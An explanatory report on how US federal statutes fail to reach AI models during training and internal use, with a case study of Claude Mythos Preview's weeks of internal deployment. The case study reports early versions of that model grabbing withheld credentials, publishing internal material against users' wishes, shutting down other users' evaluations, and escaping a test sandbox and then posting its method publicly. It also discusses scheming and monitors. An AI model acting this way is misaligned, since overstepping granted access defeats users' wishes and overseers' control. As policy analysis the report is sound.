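# US federal law and AI models before release: training and internal use

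## How a model is built and used before release, and what gives an agency power to act

No single federal statute governs the development of artificial intelligence in the United States. Federal agencies apply older laws on subjects such as consumer protection, lending and exports, and most of those laws take effect only when a company markets or sells a product or uses it to make a decision about a person. A new AI model can take months to reach that point. Until then, its developer trains it, tests it for dangerous abilities and often uses it in its own business, and few agencies have the power to ask about this work or stop it. This gap matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop them.

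### From pretraining to release

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model. The developer gives the model a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, to make the right answers more likely. Pretraining a frontier model takes many thousands of chips running for weeks or months. The learned values of the parameters are called the model weights. At two bytes each, the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters take up about 800 gigabytes. They fit on a portable drive, and anyone who has them can run the model.

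A newly pretrained model continues text fluently but follows instructions badly, so the developer trains it further with examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This further training can also turn the model into a capable agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor. Developers also use this stage to teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

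Tests for dangerous capabilities measure, for example, whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. These tests can produce findings during training. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, as defined in the company's safety framework, and it confined work on the model to research environments with higher security. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing capacity for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the following week, while capacity for other models rose enough to offset about 85 percent of the drop.

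At some point in this sequence, the developer's staff start using the model in their own work. The company may later offer a preview to chosen partners, and may then open the model to the public through an app or a paid programming interface. Release means making a model available to anyone outside the developer, so it begins with the preview.

The length of internal use before release varies considerably. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) collects the few publicly known cases: OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before release, and its speech model Voice Engine for more than a year. Anthropic later used Claude Mythos Preview internally for weeks. A long period of internal use can be a sign of caution. Stix and colleagues commend OpenAI for using the Voice Engine prototype to conduct safety research and design safeguards.

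### Internal use

Internal use, or internal deployment, is the use of a model only inside the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development, when a tool exists but does no operational work yet. A model in internal use already performs tasks and produces value for the company. The two are hard to separate in practice because the same work can be both use and testing. For example, an engineer who has a new model repair the company's code also learns where the model fails.

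Kwon and Casper find three main differences between internal use and release, the most obvious being safeguards. Companies usually train a released model to refuse harmful requests, add filters and restrict what customers may do with it. Inside the company, researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Companies allow this because the users are known employees and safeguards can reduce performance. But the internal model may also have permissions that no customer's version would have, such as reading the company's private code, changing experimental code or launching training runs.

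Customers and employees also have different access to the model. A customer uses it through an interface that meters and logs each request, while an employee may be able to rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any request) or connect the model to other tools. Stix and colleagues give the example of an employee who instructs a model always to act in the employee's interest. They also point out that a model's user can be another AI system, which calls on it with little human involvement.

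Released and internal models also differ in purpose. A released model serves outside customers and has limited access to sensitive data. A developer can use an internal model to analyse detailed records of user behaviour, plan business strategy from confidential information, or design and run experiments for the next model. Kwon and Casper give particular weight to AI research because what a company does with its internal models now helps determine which models it can release later, and how soon.

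When Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025, much of this was inference, and they said that no public evidence existed on the permissions internal models held. The developers have since published a good deal about their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls that multiple "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output over working without AI, and the company thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

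In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure that covers more than code. It sorts research and development work into six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means a person supplied a high-level goal, Claude did most of the task from end to end, and people supervised, checked and made the final decision. None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, and the company acknowledges that the boundary between AI that leads and AI that collaborates is partly a matter of judgement.

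According to the same figures, about 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's internal platform at any moment, and they made over a billion decisions in August. Automated monitors checked actions before they took effect and blocked about 0.002 percent, or roughly 20,000 that month.

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, whereas before June they had put in fewer workdays than people did. People still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Over six months, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

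### The harms said to arise before release

Stix and colleagues wrote the first long treatment of what could go wrong at this stage. They mention two commonly raised dangers only in a footnote, as outside the paper's scope. The first is theft of the model's weights. A foreign state or a competitor could break into the developer's systems and copy the model, even if the developer had decided not to release it. The second is misuse by insiders. A rogue employee could use an unrestricted model for private ends, or tamper with training data so that a hidden loyalty passes from one generation of models to the next. Both dangers can arise without any advance in AI capabilities if a developer has a valuable model and weak security.

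Most of the analysis concerns loss of control and the unseen acceleration of AI research. Loss of control could result from scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model that worked on AI research could gather computing power and influence the training of its successors, and its developers might notice too late. The evidence in April 2025 was thin. Researchers had observed some incompetent scheming in controlled settings, but the rest of this scenario was a prediction.

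The risk from acceleration does not depend on AI scheming. If AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, a company could move far ahead of what outsiders believe possible, leaving governments little time to prepare. Stix and colleagues argue that a small group could use such a lead to undermine democratic government. That outcome remains speculative, but the developers' 2026 figures support the premise that AI would do a large share of the research. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the acceleration was creating new dangers and called for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

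### What an agency needs before it can act

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress has given it. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers that power. Even a serious danger does not by itself give an agency authority. A president can direct an agency to use the authority it has, but an executive order cannot grant authority that Congress has not.

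An agency's power over a model before release therefore depends on what triggers the law, whether the agency can demand information, and whether it can stop or change the conduct. Drug regulation shows how these elements can fit together. A company that wants to try a new drug on people must first submit its trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration. Before the company has sold anything, the proposed trial triggers the law, the submission gives the agency its information, and the agency can put the trial on hold.

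A trigger is the event that must occur before a statute applies. In most of the federal laws that agencies apply to AI, the trigger is an event such as a sale, an export or a lending decision. A company that trains a model and keeps it in-house may do none of these. Lawmakers who want an earlier trigger have often chosen a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a law covers a model or its developer. A common threshold is 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication.

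A rule of thumb gives the computation for a given model:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and training needs about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Suppose the developer of the imaginary model with 400 billion parameters pretrains it on 40 trillion tokens:

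6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

The result is just under 10^26. With 42 trillion tokens, it would be about 1.01 × 10^26, just over. In this hypothetical example, a 5 percent change in the training data can determine whether a law applies.

A compute threshold is useful because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But compute is only a loose measure of capability, since better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. The formula also covers only pretraining. Whether reinforcement learning and other later training count towards the total depends on the wording of each law.

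Even a well-drafted trigger is of little use to an agency that cannot tell when a company has met it. Information-gathering power is the legal power to demand documents or answers, and it is separate from the power to forbid or order something. Even if a developer does not cooperate, evidence about a released model can come from user complaints, researchers' tests, and scrutiny by journalists and competitors. Internal use produces almost no such evidence. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem that can result. To show that a law covers a company, a regulator may need to know how much computation the company used or what its model can do, but it may have no right to demand those facts until it has shown that the law covers the company.

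Voluntary disclosure fills part of the gap, but developers decide what to reveal. The nonprofit evaluator METR received unusually deep access to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a sound commercial reason, and possibly a sound safety reason, but the public cannot check the conclusions against the redacted evidence. OpenAI favours legally requiring itself and other companies to track publicly how far AI has come towards improving itself.

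The power to stop or change a company's conduct is separate from the right to obtain information. Depending on the statute, an agency may be able to refuse a licence in advance, ask a court to halt a practice, impose a fine afterwards, or require a company to destroy data and the models it built from them. An agency with only a right to information could conclude from a developer's test results that a model was dangerous and still lack the authority to delay its use.

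## Claude Mythos Preview: weeks of internal use before the announcement

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, 42 days before the company announced the model on 7 April. Most of what the public knows about those weeks comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document of more than 240 pages on the model's tests and behaviour, published with the announcement. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the model was available internally for six weeks or more before the announcement, which fits the dates in the *System Card*.

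The model was also used outside Anthropic for part of that time. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), many partner organisations had already been using it for several weeks by 7 April, so release probably began in March.

### The 24-hour review

Early signs during training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. Anthropic had previously let staff use a new model as soon as evaluations during training showed it was ready. This time the company kept the model out of its agentic internal tools for 24 hours to check whether it might damage Anthropic's own systems. A team of alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. In one, they replayed a week of prompts that employees had given to coding agents. In another, security specialists pressed the model to steal its own weights, and it refused. Research leaders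 reviewed the results and lifted the block.

The review missed the behaviour that later worried Anthropic most. Over the following weeks, the company observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. In several cases, the model searched a computer's memory and obtained credentials that staff had withheld. Once, it put internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes. When asked to stop one evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations belonging to all other users.

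In the best-known incident, which happened during a test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sandbox, a computer with access to only a few online services, and to message the researcher in charge. The model did both. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

Anthropic admits it did not know how much risk these early versions posed when it first gave them to staff. It attributes the incidents to reckless attempts to finish assigned tasks, reports no sign of a hidden goal, and says later training greatly reduced such incidents. In April it rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for its previous models. It raised the rating to low for the successors it released in September, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

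No federal rule in force on 24 February required Anthropic to tell anyone that the model existed, to hold the 24-hour review or to act on its results. President Biden's 2023 executive order had required companies to report on their largest training runs, but the Trump administration had rescinded it. California law did impose some duties concerning internal use, but Anthropic owed them to state officials. Anthropic also had no general federal duty to report the later incidents, so an official who wanted to ask about them would first have had to learn of them from the company.

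### What the tests showed

For about a month before the announcement, Anthropic's security researchers studied how well the model could find and exploit software flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that, when a user told it to, the model could find and exploit zero-day flaws (flaws the software's developers did not yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser.

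The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where the weak points were, and ran the program to test its guesses. A second copy of the model then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. Human specialists validated the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the people who maintain the software.

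Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would have let a remote attacker crash the machine. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a computer remotely and had a working attack by morning.

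Mythos Preview turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. The test was easier than attacking a real browser because it left out some of Firefox's defences, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed.

In tests by outside groups, the model was the first to complete one simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulation of industrial control equipment, and it found no new way out of a sandbox with up-to-date software and correct settings. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the model as a step up from earlier frontier models.

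Carlini and colleagues attribute these abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic had not set out to build a hacking tool, so a law that applied only when a developer intended to build a cyberweapon would not have covered this model. A law that required capability tests would have been more likely to catch it.

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic held details of thousands of serious flaws in other organisations' software, and maintainers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Federal law imposed no general duty on the company to give these details to the government or the maintainers. The timetable for disclosure came from Anthropic's own policy, which is to publish details no later than 135 days after reporting a flaw. Federal law punishes breaking into other people's computers, but that does not cover a researcher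 who attacks a copy of a program on the company's own machines.

### Who in government knew, and when

The public first heard of the model on 26 March, when Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had mistakenly left a draft blog post about it in a data store that anyone could search. The company then confirmed that it was testing the model with "early access customers".

Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. It is unclear when those warnings began. On 10 April, Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reported that the company had warned officials "at least a month ago". That would mean about 10 March or earlier, but the Axios article of 29 March gives no starting date. An Anthropic official later told The Hill that the company had briefed senior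 officials across the government before external release, which may mean before the announcement or before the earlier trials with partners.

A company official named two of the agencies in Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026): the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks and critical infrastructure, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In each case, officials learned only what Anthropic chose to tell them. They could ask for more, but no AI statute required the company to answer.

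On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, under a programme called Project Glasswing, it would let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The programme included eleven launch partners, among them Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It did not need federal approval for this plan, and would not have needed it for a general launch that day.

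A briefing did not give an agency access to the model. Two weeks after the announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA still could not use it, although the National Security Agency (NSA) could. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST that tests AI models, was reportedly testing it, and the Treasury was negotiating for access. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that civilian departments such as Treasury and Energy wanted the model because it could show them where banks, the electric grid and local governments were vulnerable.

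The "blacklist" in that title came from a contract dispute. Anthropic had insisted on limits to military use of its models, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using its products. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, used Mythos Preview anyway. Reuters reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told an audience in Washington that the dispute should not get in the way of the company's concern for national security. The government had leverage as a customer and could refuse to buy from Anthropic, but that gave it no control over what Anthropic did with the model.

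Anthropic gave further briefings in May, to the chief information officers of federal agencies on the 7th and 8th and to members of the House Homeland Security Committee in the middle of the month, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). By then, the company's staff had been using the model for more than ten weeks.

### Luck or a working system?

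*The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an April 2026 essay in Just Security, an online journal of national security law, presents the case as a warning. It argues that the country was lucky, because no regulator had the authority to make Anthropic hold the model back and no government could have stopped the company from releasing it widely. It notes that California's law on frontier models requires developers to disclose capabilities but does not let regulators halt deployment.

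A footnote in Anthropic's system card strongly supports this view. The company writes there that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold the model. Neither the law nor the company's main published safety policy required the decision, so it depended on management's judgement. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the public relied on a handful of private actors who were not accountable to it. Anthropic also finds it "alarming" that the industry is heading towards superhuman systems without stronger mechanisms to ensure safety.

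The essay's claim about stopping the company needs one qualification. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign nationals' access to two later Anthropic models, so the government had some power over who could receive such a model. That power applies only when there is an export or a disclosure to a foreign person, and it is much narrower than a general power to review a model before release.

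A more favourable reading is that the voluntary system worked. Anthropic delayed its staff's use of the model, warned officials before the public knew of it, and gave up the revenue from a general launch. Defenders got a head start on fixing flaws. Anthropic also published an embarrassing account of its oversights, and outsiders would otherwise know little about the internal incidents. Even Just Security calls the company's choices reasonable.

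It is also unclear whether a regulator would have chosen better. Some security experts told Fortune that releasing the model would make the world safer, because every defender could then use it, not just Anthropic's chosen partners. An agency with the power to forbid release would have had to settle that disagreement within weeks, using evidence that came mostly from Anthropic.

The evidence that Anthropic limited access through its own restraint is stronger than the evidence that the testing agreements led it to do so. Government organisations were among the outside groups that tested the model, and Anthropic included outside results in its overall risk assessment. But Anthropic says it limited access because of the cyber capabilities that appeared in its own testing. Officials may have influenced the decision privately, but Anthropic does not credit them in its published account.

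The two readings are compatible, since the first concerns power and the second concerns the result, but the first matters more for policy. A good decision by Anthropic is some evidence of how Anthropic will behave next time, but little evidence of how another developer with the same capabilities and different priorities would behave. Just Security raises the possibility of a company that publishes its model weights, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did in January 2025, and nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

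The essay's main remedy would still not cover much of this case. It proposes letting regulators pause a model when its developer wants to make it broadly available, but keeping them out of training and testing. That power would have mattered if Anthropic had planned a general launch in April, but it would not have applied on 24 February, when staff began using the model. The essay also suggests a licence for training runs above a compute threshold, which would apply before release. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh 2026), by Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, also argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases.

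### Outside access by agreement

Since April, the government and the companies have expanded voluntary access to unreleased models. CAISI has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024, and has renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

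The new agreements cover tests before and after release. Developers may give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. A model with safeguards may refuse a dangerous request that it is able to carry out, so testers who see only refusals cannot measure that ability.

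An executive order in June created a voluntary 30-day review window for the most cyber-capable models but gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without them, outsiders cannot fully assess what the companies and the government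 have committed to.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a private evaluator, access similar to an employee's. In principle, evaluators with this access could learn of a model like Mythos Preview when employees start using it, while outside testers must wait for the developer to offer access.

METR decides what to write, and Anthropic cannot veto its reports but can require narrow redactions. Even narrow redactions can matter a great deal, as Anthropic's did in METR's November report on research acceleration. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

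OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. The agreed scope may matter as much as either right, because assessors are not assured of seeing projects outside it.

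Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily access better than their legal position. Federal law gives bank examiners the right to inspect a bank's records, and the agencies that employ them can order the bank to change its practices. No federal statute required Anthropic or OpenAI to give evaluators access, and none requires either company to continue it. If METR's staff concluded that a model was too dangerous for internal use, they could tell Anthropic and publish a report, subject to redaction, but they could not order the company to stop using the model.

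## What triggers the main federal statutes

Because of their wording, few of the main federal statutes apply to a developer that keeps its model in-house. Suppose a developer with a few hundred employees finishes training a general-purpose model in January. Until the end of December, only its own researchers use the model, to write code and run experiments for the next one. Four statutes, on credit, employment, medical devices and consumer products, show how little of that year federal law covers.

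### A year of internal use

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars a "creditor" from discriminating against an "applicant" in "any aspect of a credit transaction" (Department of Justice, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*). A creditor is a person or company that regularly extends, renews, continues or arranges credit. The trigger is a credit transaction, and the imaginary developer lends to nobody. It could train its model on decades of biased lending records without breaking this act, as long as nobody used the model on a person seeking credit.

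Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers employers with 15 or more employees, so it already applies to the developer's own hiring. The text published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, bars a covered employer from refusing to hire someone on one of those grounds, or from acting to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees or applicants" in ways that deprive them of opportunities. An employment decision or practice triggers the statute, and a model that only writes research code plays no part in either.

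Whether the device provisions of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act apply depends on a product's purpose and whether it is sold. A medical device is, broadly, a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360. Registration of producers of drugs or devices*, a manufacturer must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at least 90 days before introducing a device into interstate commerce "for commercial distribution". This requirement applies only to companies that must register with the FDA, and the section exempts companies that make devices "solely for use in research, teaching, or chemical analysis and not for sale".

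The FDA's regulations narrow the trigger further. *§ 807.3 Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, limits commercial distribution to devices "held or offered for sale" and excludes transfers between parts of the same company. The developer's research model is not a device because it has no medical purpose. Even a model built to read X-rays could move between the company's offices without triggering the 90-day notice.

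The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 has a somewhat earlier trigger, because it can apply to a product manufactured for sale before anyone buys it. The U.S. Code's *§ 2068. Prohibited acts* makes it unlawful to "sell, offer for sale, manufacture for sale, distribute in commerce, or import" a consumer product that violates an applicable safety rule. But the reach of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) depends largely on the definition of "consumer product", as the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* explains. The CPSC's *Consumer Product Safety Act* (2011), a compilation of the statute, defines the term as an article produced or distributed for sale to consumers or for their personal use. A research tool for the developer's engineers does not fit that definition, and it is uncertain whether a model without a physical product counts as an "article".

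So the developer can go from January to December without triggering any of the four statutes, but other federal laws can still apply. The Federal Trade Commission Act can apply to how a company obtained its training data, the Defense Production Act allows the government to demand some information from industry, and export law may apply if foreign employees gain access to controlled technology. Each is limited, and none gives the government a general power to review a model before its developer uses it.

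### One change at a time

If a developer's personnel department uses an unreleased model to rank job applicants, Title VII applies fully because the company is using it to classify applicants.

An applicant could bring a claim without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. Under disparate-impact rules, the applicant must show that the employer "uses a particular employment practice" that disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if it refuses to adopt an alternative practice that serves its needs with less disparate impact.

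A claimant normally has to identify the specific practice that caused the harm, which could be difficult when a model's ranking depends on billions of parameters. Under Title VII, however, a court may treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. Federal enforcement of disparate-impact law has weakened since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, but private claimants can still sue.

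The EEOC could investigate how the model ranks people, demand relevant evidence and sue the company. It could not use those powers to find out whether the model helps build weapons or has tried to escape from a test environment, because neither concerns employment discrimination.

If a bank used the model to decide on loans, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would apply to the bank. The act could also apply to the developer, depending on its role, because the implementing regulation defines a creditor to include anyone who regularly participates in the decision whether to extend credit. A developer that only licensed the software would have a good argument that it did not participate, but one that set the approval rules and ran the process for the bank might be a creditor.

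If the developer offers the model to one hospital, whether device law applies depends on the model's purpose. A model offered for finding tumours in scans is almost certainly a medical device, however many customers it has, while one that drafts billing letters is not.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain programs that support clinical decisions from the definition of a device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes how the agency applies that exclusion. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, sets out the conditions, one of which is that the software must not be intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image. The tumour-finding model fails that condition, so the exclusion does not cover it.

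The developer would have to go to the FDA before selling the model for this purpose. The 90-day notice is the usual route for a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market, while a novel or high-risk device needs a fuller review. Waiting until delivery would be risky. The FDA's *Commercial Distribution with Regard to Premarket Notification (Section 510(k))* (1987), a policy on devices already on the market in 1976, accepts that an advertisement or other offer for sale can put a device into commercial distribution before any buyer receives it. If the hospital first wanted to try the model on patients, the FDA's rules for clinical studies would apply, and a study that posed a significant risk to patients would need the agency's approval before it began.

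The hospital sale would not trigger the Consumer Product Safety Act, because the definition of a consumer product excludes medical devices, but building the model into a talking toy would. The manufacturer must have an accredited laboratory test samples of any toy subject to a children's safety rule before distributing it. The existing toy rules deal mainly with physical hazards such as small parts and lead. Although the Act applies as early as "manufacture for sale," the Commission has no safety rule on AI model capabilities that it could enforce at that stage.

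After these changes, four or more agencies could be examining the same model, each for a different use. None would have gained authority over the research use that began in January. For example, the FDA could keep the tumour-finding product off the market while the developer's researchers continued using the same underlying model to design its successor.

### Drugs, chemicals and reactors

Some federal laws apply well before a sale. *Introduction* (Cooper, 2020), the opening chapter of a textbook on food and drug law, describes the usual path of a new drug: laboratory tests, then tests in animals and people, then FDA review before the company may distribute it. Before testing a drug on people, the company must submit its trial plans as part of an investigational new drug application and then wait 30 days. The FDA can also halt a trial that is already under way.

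Exposing people to the drug triggers the requirement to file this application. A company can synthesise a compound and test it in cells or animals without filing. It can also ship the compound to another laboratory for such work, if the label warns that the drug is not for use in humans. The law still affects some of this research indirectly, because safety studies that a company later submits to the FDA must meet the agency's standards for laboratory practice.

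Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act applies even earlier. A company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it manufactures a new chemical for commercial purposes. Since the 2016 amendments, the company must also wait until the EPA has reviewed the notice and made a finding about the chemical's risk. The agency can restrict or prohibit manufacture, or require more testing.

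This trigger does not require a sale. The EPA's rules treat manufacture for a company's own use as commercial, so a company that makes a new chemical only as an ingredient for its own factory usually still has to notify the agency. Among the three regimes, this rule is the closest parallel to internal use of an AI model.

The act's research exemption covers small quantities made solely for research and development, including the development of a product. The law sets no fixed weight limit, but the quantity can be no more than the research reasonably requires. A technically qualified person must supervise the work, and the company must warn those who handle the substance of any risk to their health. The company does not have to notify the EPA, so the agency may not know about the research.

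Nuclear law has the earliest trigger of the three. A private company generally needs a permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it starts to build a reactor, and a licence before it operates one. Without the permit, it can design the reactor and do limited work on the site, such as clearing land. Research reactors also need a licence, even small ones at universities, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the NRC to regulate them only as much as is needed to protect the public and national security.

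These three approaches would treat the imaginary developer very differently. A rule modelled on drug trials might not apply at any point in the year, because nobody outside the company was exposed to the model, although one could argue that employees were. A rule modelled on chemicals would require notice in January or earlier unless the work counted as research, and the company and the regulator would probably disagree about whether a year of writing production code was research. A rule modelled on reactors would require a permit before training started, whatever the purpose.

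Kwon and Casper also contrast AI with drugs and nuclear power. The NRC has inspectors on site with access to monitoring data, and the FDA receives results while drug trials are still under way. In both industries, unlike in AI, regulators get information when the risks are least understood.

### Did Congress choose late triggers?

These regimes show that Congress can write an early trigger when it wants one. The late triggers in other laws may therefore be deliberate, and in one case there is direct evidence of this. According to a note in the U.S. Code, the original Consumer Product Safety Act let the Commission set up procedures to ensure that manufacturers notified it of new consumer products before distributing them. Congress repealed that power in August 1981.

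Congress also made a deliberate choice in the 2016 Cures Act, when it considered how device law should apply to medical software and took some software out of the FDA's reach. Neither decision concerned frontier models, however. Even the power repealed in 1981 would have covered only products on their way to consumers, so the Commission could not have used it to learn about a model in internal use.

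The inference is much weaker for the civil-rights statutes. Congress wrote them to stop unfair treatment of workers and borrowers, which occurs when an employer or lender makes a decision, so a trigger at that point is early enough. The absence of any rule on training in a 1964 employment law does not show that Congress judged training safe. Kwon and Casper attribute the gaps in newer AI laws to assumptions inherited from product regulation: that development and use happen at separate times, that risk comes from external use, and that duties should begin when a product enters the market.

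In drug law, Congress moved the trigger earlier in 1938 and again in 1962, both times only after serious harm. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The sedative thalidomide later exposed a gap in the control of drug trials. The FDA had not approved thalidomide for sale in the United States, but its would-be seller had distributed it to more than a thousand American doctors for supposed trials. In 1962, after the drug had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies elsewhere, Congress strengthened control over trials.

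Opponents of early triggers for AI can reply that the comparison is unfair. Regulators of drugs, chemicals and reactors deal with known hazards, such as poisoning and radiation, and can apply tests that experts broadly accept. A toxicologist can use animal studies to estimate a safe first dose for a human trial, but no comparable test establishes that a frontier model is safe for internal use. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, missed the behaviour that later worried the company most.

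The reply is strong as an argument against requiring official approval. An agency that can forbid a training run needs a standard for when to do so, and without one it may refuse harmless projects or approve dangerous ones. It also needs to know what it is approving. A drug's molecule stays the same throughout a trial, but a developer can keep retraining an internal model and connecting it to new tools. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems may change faster than released ones because no customers depend on a stable version. A law triggered by each "new" model would have to define how much change makes a model new.

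The reply is less convincing as history. Congress required licences for reactors in 1954, three years before the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear power plant began operating. The dangers of radiation were known, but the industry had no record of safe commercial designs. The EPA often knows little about the particular chemical it is reviewing. Companies must submit the safety data they have, but the act does not generally require them to run new tests before filing, and most notices have included no data on health effects. EPA scientists then estimate the risk partly from similar chemicals.

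A lack of agreed tests is therefore a better argument against a licence than against a duty to notify. A notice can be useful because the government does not yet know what the hazards are. But someone must prepare the notice and keep it confidential, and an agency that receives alarming information may soon ask for the power to act on it. Whether notification is worth these drawbacks for AI is a political question that the wording of older statutes cannot settle.

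### Why agencies cannot simply read old statutes more broadly

If Congress does not act, an agency might try to read an old statute broadly enough to cover model development. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed laws that could support such an attempt. They asked whether the government could track and license frontier AI chips and the creation and dissemination of models. Their short answer was "no", although they thought several laws could be used for part of this.

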